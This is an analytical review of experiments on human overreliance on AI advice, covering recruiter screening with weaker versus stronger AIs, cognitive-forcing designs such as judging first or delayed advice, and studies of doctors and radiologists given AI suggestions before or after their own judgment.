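The two imperfect AIs raised the accuracy of decisions by similar amounts, 3.1 percentage points for the weaker one and 2.1 for the stronger. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 4 points for the weaker AI to an advantage of about 2 points for the stronger.

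The case for the weaker AI therefore depends on the confidence-weighted score, which rose by 0.29 with the weaker AI, compared with 0.08 with the stronger one (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). But this score can rise without better decisions. Recruiters were right about three times in four, so a group that felt surer about everything would score higher on average. The extra correct decisions explain only about a third of the gap between the two AIs. The rest would appear if recruiters with the weaker AI were simply more confident, by just over a quarter of a step on the five-step scale. They may instead have been better at telling their good decisions from their bad ones, but the average score can't show which explanation is right.

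The difference in time is much more convincing. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger AI, and 10 seconds longer than those with none. Recruiters with the stronger AI were only 1.4 seconds faster than those without AI, well within the margin of error, so it is hard to say that the stronger AI made anyone less attentive. Dell'Acqua's model does not predict that the weaker AI would slow recruiters down compared with having no AI, because in the model any informative AI reduces checking.

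It is also unclear what recruiters did with the extra time. The number of clicks did not differ reliably between the two AIs (p = 0.29), so recruiters probably spent most of the extra time on the same information, perhaps puzzling over advice that contradicted them.

The extra time also shrank quickly. Compared with having no AI, the weaker AI added 12.5 seconds per application in the first 16 of the 32 scored applications and 7.8 seconds in the last 16. Dell'Acqua suggests that recruiters grew tired but also more efficient, since their accuracy did not suffer. But the effect fell by more than a third from the first half to the second, so it may not last through a month of screening.

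### Errors caught and good advice rejected

Every decision was a yes or a no, so a group's accuracy and its rate of agreement with the AI together determine how many of the AI's errors it caught. Dell'Acqua does not report this number, but the table above is enough to estimate it. Per 100 applications, recruiters with the stronger AI caught about 8 of its 15 errors and rejected about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Those with the weaker AI caught about 24 of its 25 errors and rejected about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations.

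The estimate that recruiters caught 24 out of 25 of the weaker AI's errors is suspiciously high. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, and the instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls, which should be harder than most cases. The 53% agreement rate behind the estimate is also oddly low. Recruiters who never saw the advice would agree with a 75% accurate AI about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. But even at 61% agreement, recruiters would have caught nearly four-fifths of the weaker AI's errors, compared with about half of the stronger AI's.

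So the weaker AI probably did make people better at catching errors, as its supporters hope, but these people gained little because they also rejected a larger share of good advice. Even users of the near-perfect AI overruled it in 15% of cases, and were wrong every time, although they knew it was more than 99% accurate and had tried it on eight practice applications.

Dell'Acqua also tries to show statistically that following the AI more often made decisions worse, by comparing only the recruiters with the 75% and 85% AIs. The estimated effect on correct decisions is close to zero and very uncertain. The method also assumes that which AI a recruiter had affected accuracy only by changing how often the recruiter followed it. That assumption cannot hold here, because the two AIs gave advice of different quality.

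### Experience and learning

Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's benefit mainly to experienced recruiters, who he believes are more likely to think for themselves. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience in recruitment, the weaker AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the stronger by 1.0. The rest gained 0.4 points from the weaker AI and 2.5 from the stronger. Recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before gained 4.6 points from the weaker AI and 0.6 from the stronger. Independence was a handicap with the near-perfect AI, which raised accuracy by 10.9 points for recruiters with considerable recruitment experience and 16.8 for the others.

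*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites this result as evidence that recruiters stop paying attention when they use AI. The evidence is weak because the less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, or about a dozen for each version of the experiment, and the differences between the two imperfect AIs are smaller than the margins of error.

The claim that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI has even less support. The weaker AI's advantage over no AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second. Recruiters in every group became more accurate, including those without AI, whose accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.8%.

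### The popular version

Ethan Mollick's *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an excerpt from his book *Co-Intelligence*, brought the experiment to a wide audience. He writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those without AI on both measures, although neither difference was statistically reliable. Mollick also says they did not improve over time, but their accuracy rose from about 73% to 76% between the two halves. The experiment doesn't support his claim that they became less skilled in their own judgment, because nobody tested them without AI afterwards.

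In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) points out that a recruiter who blindly followed the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points more than either group with an imperfect AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI were as accurate as it would have been alone, while those with the stronger AI were considerably less accurate than it would have been. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

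That is the right conclusion for an employer who cares only about mathematics scores and has an AI like this one. Dell'Acqua gives several reasons why real employers keep people involved, including that recruiters may know things the AI doesn't and that applicants can tailor their CVs to fool an algorithm. These reasons had little chance to matter in his experiment, because the people in the survey had not written CVs to get past software and recruiters saw only limited information about each of them. Inattention would do more harm where a person has more to contribute, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that harm a weaker AI would prevent.

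### Did the numbers or the words matter?

Collins also questions whether recruiters were responding to the AI's accuracy. The instructions said that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The company was "very pleased" with the first AI's candidates and "pleased" with the second's. Collins suspects that some of these words influenced recruiters and that the percentages had no effect. Eight practice applications would have done little to correct a false impression, since an AI with 75% accuracy makes two mistakes in eight on average and one with 85% accuracy makes about one.

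If the wording was responsible, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it less enthusiastically. Collins proposes testing this by giving the stronger AI the weaker one's description, apart from the percentage. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but thinks the difference in time is more likely to hold up. That seems reasonable, since the evidence for the difference in time is stronger.

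No replication appears to have been published. The study has remained a working paper since 2022, and *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article by Dell'Acqua and others, still lists it as one. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is a fair description of the results for the time recruiters spent but not for their accuracy.

If a replication did find lower accuracy with a stronger AI, either lost effort or double-counted evidence could be the cause. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who double-counts evidence. If she and the AI both rely on a candidate's degree, she treats their agreement as two separate reasons to believe that he is good at mathematics. A stronger AI gives her more evidence to double-count, which can lower her accuracy if she fully trusts the AI and the overlap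 between their evidence exceeds one half on the model's scale. In simulations, a rule that adjusted her trust recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost none with a weak one. Asking for her judgment first would not solve this problem by itself, because she could still count the degree once in her own answer and again in the AI's.

### Custom AI and stronger incentives

Dell'Acqua suggests that firms develop "custom AI" tailored to keep people engaged, rather than simply use worse algorithms. He says this AI might perform suboptimally but doesn't describe it further. He also thinks that stronger incentives or more engaging tasks might make people less likely to stop paying attention.

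Dell'Acqua's recruiters already had a bonus for accuracy, and later experiments give mixed evidence on whether money helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accurate ratings left people's accuracy without AI almost unchanged, at 68.9% compared with 67.3% (p = 0.30). It also did not significantly improve their accuracy with AI or reduce overreliance. By contrast, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that financial stakes made people more willing to override AI advice and more accurate when they received it. Overriding more often helps when the advice is bad, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters were already overriding too much. An incentive would have had to make them more selective about when to override, which is what Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus was meant to do.

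### What judging first would have to achieve

Among the experiment's possible implications, the HBS AI Institute lists interfaces that prompt people to engage before they see a recommendation. But all of Dell'Acqua's AI groups used the advice-first workflow, so the experiment did not test whether such interfaces would work better than a weaker AI.

With the 85% AI, a decide-first workflow would need to raise recruiters' accuracy by just one percentage point to match their accuracy with the weaker AI. It would take less of their time than the weaker AI if it added less than about 11 seconds per application. To match the 85% AI working alone, it would need to raise their accuracy by more than ten points.

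Suppose a recruiter's first answers are right 72% of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will then disagree with the 85% AI on about 34 applications in 100. The AI will be right on 23 or 24 of these, and she will be right on about 11. If she always switches to the AI's answer, she ends up at 85%, and if she never does, she stays at 72%. To beat the AI, she has to keep more right answers than wrong ones when they disagree, although about twice as many of her answers in those cases are wrong. Recording a first answer shows her where they disagree, but she still has to work out when she is right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and that the best policy for the cases people handled was to show them the full prediction.

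## Online experiments with first answers, delays and advice on request

Online experiments have tested how well people choose between their own first answer and an AI's, and whether delaying the AI's advice or showing it only on request helps as much as having people answer first. Most participants were crowd workers earning a few dollars for a short session, so they had less knowledge than professionals would and less reason to care about their answers.

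### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran the first test of cognitive forcing with AI advice, using photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. Someone guessing at random would find the main carbohydrate source about 10% of the time and the best swap about 1% of the time.

They recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. They dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had used only designs that the paper doesn't report, which left 199. Each participant did two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was practice, and the simulated AI was wrong on 3 of the other 12.

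One design had no AI. Two plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people either gave a first answer that they could update after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to reveal it.

Whenever the AI made a mistake, it overlooked the main carbohydrate source and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrates, which contained few anyway. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who compared this list with the photograph could see that something was missing, which made these errors easier to check than most AI errors at work.

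The table groups the designs as the paper does. The rows for meals the AI got right are approximate because they come from arithmetic on the published averages.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| – when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| – when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
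| – when the AI was right | 17% | 46% | 41% |
| – when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

### Where the gain went

People without an AI found the main carbohydrate source in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. With plain explanations they found it in only 8%, so advice that was usually good made people much worse at judging these meals. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss. People with forcing still chose the AI's wrong ingredient on 48% of these meals, compared with 64% under the plain designs.

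Overall accuracy didn't improve. Across all meals, results with forcing and with plain explanations differed by only one or two points, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Judging by the standard errors, forcing could have done anything from lowering the share of carbohydrate sources people found by about 5 points to raising it by about 6.

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which added nearly 5 points to overall accuracy. It lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the other three quarters, which took away nearly 4. If those two effects stayed the same for every AI, forcing would raise overall accuracy when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time and lower it when the AI was right more often. The effects would surely change with a different AI, and the estimate of the loss is rough. Still, the simulated AI was right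 75% of the time, which is close to that break-even point, and an employer with a 95% accurate AI should not expect the same result.

The figures suggest that forcing made people better at telling good advice from bad, not just more likely to ignore the AI. If it had only made them rely on their own judgment more often, whatever the AI suggested, they would have had to ignore the AI on almost half of all meals to catch as many errors as they did. Their overall success at finding the main source would then have dropped to about 50%. It was 57%, so they must have kept more of the good advice than they would have in that case.

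They would still have done much better by copying the AI every time, which would have given them 75%. People using the plain designs also fell far short of this, missing the main source on more than a quarter of the meals where the AI was right. The experiment was designed to address overreliance, but on this task *underreliance* led to more mistakes. With the plain designs, it accounted for about 21 mistakes in every 100 meals, compared with about 16 from overreliance.

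Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. But only about 44 people used each design, and each person encountered only three AI errors, so a ten-point gap in errors caught could easily have gone unnoticed. The results therefore support the forcing designs as a group, but they don't show which design was responsible or that a button works as well as a first answer.

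The reported measures include people's answers and opinions but not how long they took, so it is also unclear how much extra work the forcing designs produced. The wait alone added six and a half minutes to a block of 13 meals. Every design used the same AI, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker one would have kept people as alert.

### Who benefits and who objects

Participants in this experiment showed only a mild dislike of forcing, although it is usually the evidence cited for the claim that people dislike it. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, they gave the plain designs 3.78 and the forcing designs 3.62, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust in the AI was also slightly lower with forcing, but again not reliably so. The one clear difference was that participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64).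 They liked having no AI least.

Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted the AI less, or liked the system less, did better when the AI was wrong. But a sceptical person may both dislike an AI and check it, whatever the design, so these correlations don't show that a design has to be unpleasant to work.

The results also differed with *need for cognition*, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. The researchers split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was within the margin of error.

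This is weaker evidence than it seems that forcing mainly helps the people who need it least, a pattern the paper presents as a possible source of inequality. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, forcing helped both halves by similar amounts, raising high scorers from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. The researchers tested the effect within each half but not whether the two effects differed. High scorers also had more to correct, because under the plain designs they followed the AI's wrong suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. Low scorers more often chose some other wrong ingredient, which suggests that many of them were paying little attention to either the plate or the advice.

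High scorers, the group that benefited from forcing, trusted the AI less under it and liked the system less, with preference falling from 3.75 to 3.44. Low scorers rated the two kinds of design about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who don't enjoy thinking might therefore accept stricter forcing and gain more from it. They also propose forcing people only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and reduce annoyance, but it requires a good way to predict which cases those are.

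### Predicting risk before seeing the algorithm's number

A larger experiment had already found a small advantage for judging first. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Another 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases and gave a probability in steps of 10%.

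Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction beside the profile, and others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The score for each prediction was one minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the person defaulted or broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A correct prediction made with complete certainty scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

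| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first: first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who judged first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both settings, people who judged first did better than those who saw the prediction at once (p = 0.041 and p = 0.019). Neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the four designs the researchers compared with the ordinary display, but it is reassuring that the two results agree. As in the meal experiment, no group did as well as the algorithm.

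Surprisingly, the first predictions of people who judged first (third row) were clearly better than those of people without the algorithm, though both were made under the same conditions. They were almost as good as the predictions of people who could see the algorithm's number. Green and Chen think the algorithm was training people, since the first predictions improved over the 40 defendants and improved sharply after the first borrower.

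Careless token answers would not have improved in this way, but much of the improvement may have come from learning what a typical risk looks like, which doesn't require anyone to look harder at the case. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release, so a person who answered "30%" for every defendant without reading any profiles would have scored 0.781 on average, almost exactly what the people who judged first achieved with the algorithm's help. The same approach would have scored about 0.806 with borrowers.

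Judging first also didn't teach people when to trust the algorithm. In both settings, people who happened to get cases on which the algorithm did better rated it as *less* accurate. Designs in which people matched the algorithm's prediction more often had higher average scores, so the successful designs don't seem to have worked by making people more independent.

People predicted worse when they were told the outcome after each case than when they saw the ordinary display. Each outcome was a yes or a no, and after seeing the first one, many people started predicting 0% or 100%. A recruiter's curiosity about whether she beat the AI may keep her thinking, as the formal models allow, but learning the outcomes one case at a time can also teach her to make predictions that are too extreme.

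Judging first appeared to reduce racial bias. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than people's own, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the algorithm) to 1 (adopting its number), this difference was 0.38 with the ordinary display and 0.07 when people judged first. The comparison favors the decide-first workflow because it measures the change from each person's own first prediction, which leaves out any bias already in that prediction. A second measure avoids this problem. Relative to the algorithm, people rated Black defendants 2.3 percentage points riskier than white ones with the ordinary display, and 0.6 points riskier when they judged first.

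### What a delay does

Designers of "slow technology" have long hoped that waiting encourages people to reflect. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, tested whether waiting helps people make judgments with an algorithm. They found that slower responses helped users judge the algorithm's accuracy, and suggest that a delay may be worthwhile for important decisions such as parole.

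People may also draw conclusions from the delay itself. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms. They therefore take visible effort as a sign of quality in a human but not in an algorithm, and they trust a slow algorithm less.

A delay could therefore reduce overreliance without making anyone think. Some participants in the meal experiment may have taken the message about processing the image as a sign that the AI was struggling. If so, an employer might also get people to check more by describing the AI's abilities modestly, without making them wait. The delay's effect would probably fade as staff got used to the pause. To test whether the delay makes people think or just makes the AI seem to struggle, an experimenter could tell one group that the pause is deliberate and the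 same for every case.

### Forcing with language models

A person can make a simple prediction before seeing the AI's. Doing the same with a whole report is much harder, because writing it first would defeat the purpose of having a language model draft it. Researchers have therefore mostly moved the cognitive forcing to a later stage or asked people to do only part of the work in advance.

Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States for their January 2026 paper and gave them five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had produced beforehand. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, answered the forcing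 questions, rated it again and wrote feedback.

One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another picked the plan's most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to continue. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone gave feedback accepting work that contained a planted error.

Overreliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who considered failures. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who were given no questions, which is the comparison that matters to an employer deciding whether to add the questions. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

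A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the original order, although the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no questions and 58% for considering failures. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong answers instead of right ones. Subtracting each figure from 100% restores the original order, and the mistake would also explain why the tasks with planted errors look easiest in this analysis but were hardest in the raw data. If so, the assumptions exercise may have helped after all. But the paper also gives two very different p-values for its effect compared with no questions (0.002 and 0.33), so it would be unwise to rely on the result until someone has checked the data.

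The exercises at least took little extra effort, since the groups did not differ in the overall mental load they reported. People had to look at the assumptions behind only one step of the plan, but on average they explored several, which suggests they were not just trying to get past the screen. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but doing both did not reliably improve their feedback. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions exercise, four preferred considering failures, and one preferred having no questions. One person found the assumptions exercise "more annoying than helpful".

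People answered these forcing questions after they had read the AI's work and formed an opinion of it, so the experiment doesn't test judging first. A 2025 study by Kazemitabaar and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, comes closer. Novice programmers had to reason through a solution step by step before the AI revealed its code, and this kept them engaged better than the other techniques in the study. Students have a reason to do this that recruiters lack, because they are there to learn.

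*Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles that people give language models in decision-making, cites a study as evidence that cognitive forcing can make people defer to the AI *more*. The study looked at three ways to protect users from a model's false statements, called read first, highlight and formulate, which all push users to consider their own decision first. The increased deference could happen if completing a required check makes people feel that they have already been careful. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which showing part of an AI's solution made people less likely to rely on wrong answers than giving no explanation did, but showing the whole solution worked better still. This suggests that making people fill in the gaps was less useful than giving them something complete to check.

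Judging first also offers limited protection when several AIs agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people predicted incomes, reoffending or the results of speed dates. They always gave their own answer first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Strong agreement among the AIs led people to abandon correct first answers, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. Adding a second opinion that sometimes disagrees might keep people alert without making any of the advice worse.

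All these experiments concern a single answer or document. *AI Watchdog*, which is about manipulation by chatbots, reports no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation in a longer conversation. Giving a first judgment may help little there, because the model can generate more arguments afterwards.

### Varying accuracy and order together

No published experiment seems to have directly compared a weaker AI with a decide-first workflow by randomly varying both the AI's accuracy and whether people judge first. The literature is scattered, though, so one could easily have gone unnoticed.

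Green and Chen come closest. They estimated that the ordinary display would have matched the decide-first results if the algorithm had been slightly better, by 0.91% for defendants and 1.35% for borrowers.

Their estimate is a useful guide to how much the order of advice matters, but it does not test whether people try less hard when the algorithm is better. People's scores rose almost one for one with the algorithm's, which seems to count against weakening an AI. But everybody had the same algorithm, and its score varied only because each person saw a different 40 cases. Some cases are more predictable, which helps both the algorithm and the person. People also did not know in advance how well the algorithm would do on their cases, so they had no reason to adjust their effort.

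Comparing the meal experiment with the recruiter experiment doesn't settle the question either. Forcing raised the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected from 36% to 52%. By a rough estimate, recruiters in Dell'Acqua's data rejected half of the stronger AI's errors and at least four-fifths of the weaker one's. The weaker AI seems to have had the larger effect, but a weaker AI probably makes some blunders that a stronger one avoids, and people would catch more of those even if they looked no harder. A fair comparison would count only the cases that both AIs get wrong.

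It would also need to be large. If people are right about three times in four, an experiment needs about 3,300 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two groups, and more because each person makes many decisions. Dell'Acqua had about 1,300 per group. The simplest approach would be to repeat his experiment with two or three times as many recruiters and add a group that judges each candidate before seeing the 85% accurate AI's advice. Anyone who runs the replication Collins has proposed could include that group at modest extra cost.

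## Experiments with doctors on advice before or after their own judgment

Several experiments have compared showing doctors AI advice at the start of a case with showing it after they record their own judgment, and neither order gave better results in all of them. Doctors have years of training and settled ways of working through a case, so their first judgments should be more useful than those of crowd workers, who have little knowledge to fall back on when an AI is wrong about a plate of food. Doctors may also be more reluctant to change their first judgments.

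### Marking findings on X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and say whether each of 33 possible findings was present in each X-ray. The AI gave a probability for every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. One group saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the assessment, and could then revise their answers.

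Nineteen of the 24 radiologists selected finished the task, 11 in the advice-first group and 8 in the decide-first group. The researchers had balanced the groups for experience and previous work labelling images, but with so few people, one or two unusual radiologists could shift a group's average. The correct answers came from a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier, and the researchers chose images on which the panel tended to disagree.

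Judged by the panel's majority vote, the AI was right on 94% of findings, the advice-first group on 91% and the decide-first group on 90%. These figures are a poor measure of skill, because only 7% of the findings were present and answering "no" every time would have scored 93%. The radiologists' responses to the AI's flags are more informative. The advice-first group marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the decide-first group. Most of the difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health (76% compared with 65%). The groups were close on critical findings (67% compared with 65%), perhaps because radiologists look carefully for those whatever the AI shows them.

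On the findings that experts rarely dispute, the advice-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% of the time when the AI was wrong. The decide-first group scored 94% and 66%. As in the meal experiment, the decide-first group caught more AI errors but rejected more good advice. If these differences are real, showing the advice first produces more correct answers whenever the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time, but they are small enough to be chance.

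Radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. The published error rates suggest that they also missed the most useful corrections. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged. Among the flagged findings they still left out, the AI was right at most about 30% of the time, so they were mostly right to ignore it. They removed a finding that the AI had not flagged only 18 times, perhaps because a missing red triangle is easier to overlook than a visible one. In the remaining disagreements of that kind, the AI was right roughly four-fifths of the time or more.

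Deciding first seems to have made radiologists in this study less curious about disagreements with the AI, though one hope for the workflow is that it will make people more curious. When radiologists had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the advice-first group said they would ask a colleague in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the decide-first group. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. The decide-first group often spent very little time looking at the AI's assessment and found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the advice-first group. This gap grew from under 10 percentage points for the first five images to about 30 for the last five, so familiarity did not make the decide-first group more accepting of the extra step.

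They did not lose any time, however. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

### Diagnosing written cases with a language model

The largest of these trials, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), included 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and a little over half still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

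The AI was the language model GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 27 doctors in the advice-first group pasted the case into the AI and saw its diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the decide-first group first answered using ordinary references such as medical databases, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI gave them its analysis and a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. They could then revise their answers. The table was optional for the advice-first group.

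| | Fogliato and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Findings judged correctly | Share of available points |
| AI alone | 94% | 87% (90% in the paper's summary) |
| Doctors before any advice | – | 75% |
| Advice-first | 91% | 85% |
| Decide-first | 90% | 82% |
| Time, advice-first | about 190 seconds per image | 631 seconds per case |
| Time, decide-first | about 190 seconds per image | 688 seconds per case |

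Both orders were clearly better than no AI. The advice-first group's three-point lead over the decide-first group could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a lead of nearly 8 points to a deficit of nearly 2. The trial was large enough to detect a gap of 10 points reliably, but not one of 3. The advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026).

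The extra 57 seconds under the decide-first workflow were not statistically reliable. Leaving out six doctors who did not follow the instructions widens the gap to 92 seconds and makes it statistically reliable. But all six were in the decide-first group, so leaving them out also makes the two groups less comparable.

These doctors were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of nearly 150 cases and fell in 12. These figures count score changes across all cases, while the radiologists' 5% counts revisions after disagreement, so the two aren't directly comparable. They do show that doctors can change an answer they have already recorded. The language model's analysis included reasons and criticism of the doctor's own diagnoses, whereas the radiologists saw a probability and a triangle.

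Asking the doctor first also influenced the AI's analysis, an effect that experiments with a fixed prediction could not have revealed. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't do so reliably. In 48% of a sample of 29 decide-first cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. The figure was 3% when they compared the same doctors' answers with analyses from the advice-first group, where the AI had not seen those answers. The decide-first doctors therefore got a less independent second opinion, which may account for some of their lower score. An employer can avoid this by running the AI without the doctor's answers and hiding the result until the doctor has given them.

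### Results that favour judging first

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment published in *Management Science*, reached the opposite conclusion. Physicians diagnosed cases while saying their thoughts aloud. Those who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy best. Those who saw it alongside the clinical information came next, and those without AI did worst. The recordings may help explain this result, because physicians who judged first went through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

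Thinking aloud may have contributed to this result. Doctors who have to explain their reasoning can hardly enter a token first answer, and they may find it harder to dismiss a contradiction without giving a reason. A hospital that only adds a box for the first answer would leave out the thinking aloud.

*The Devil's Advocate*, a seminar paper on 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, reports that whether doctors should see AI advice before or after making their own judgment depends on the case. The specialists diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, and each worked with both orders. Judging first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on difficult ones. The paper attributes this to professional identity, because a senior doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may take contradictory AI advice as a challenge to her authority and resist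 it. Showing the advice first reduced this resistance but risked uncritical acceptance in simpler cases. If this is right, requiring doctors to judge first can do harm in difficult cases, where they most need a second opinion.

### How each order can mislead

*Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. Doctors can anchor on the advice or on their own judgment, depending on the order. Following one patient through each order makes the difference easiest to see.

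Suppose a patient has a cough, breathlessness and a swollen calf, and the notes mention the calf near the end. The cause is a blood clot in the lung, but the AI suggests pneumonia. If the doctor sees this suggestion before making her own judgment, she looks for signs of pneumonia. The cough fits, a faint shadow on the X-ray seems to confirm it, and she stops before she reads about the calf. If she has to judge first, she reads the notes to the end, records a clot as her diagnosis, and keeps that answer when the AI disagrees.

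Now suppose the AI correctly suggests a clot, and this doctor would have diagnosed pneumonia on her own. If she sees the suggestion first, she checks for signs of a clot and finds the swollen calf. If she judges first, she has already written "pneumonia" when the AI disagrees. She attributes the swollen calf to an old injury and keeps her answer. Sticking to her first impression protected her patient when the AI was wrong, but here it stops her from correcting her own mistake.

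There is good evidence that advice can make doctors pay less attention to other information. In the experiment reported in *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's prediction and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most relevant, but radiologists using the AI did worst in those cases. Some loss of the history's benefit is reasonable, because a better reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the actual loss was about 2.6 times what a Bayesian calculation would justify. The radiologists kept working, but they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction, which undermines much of the reason for having a doctor who knows things the AI doesn't.

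Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which would have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it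 stayed at 63%.

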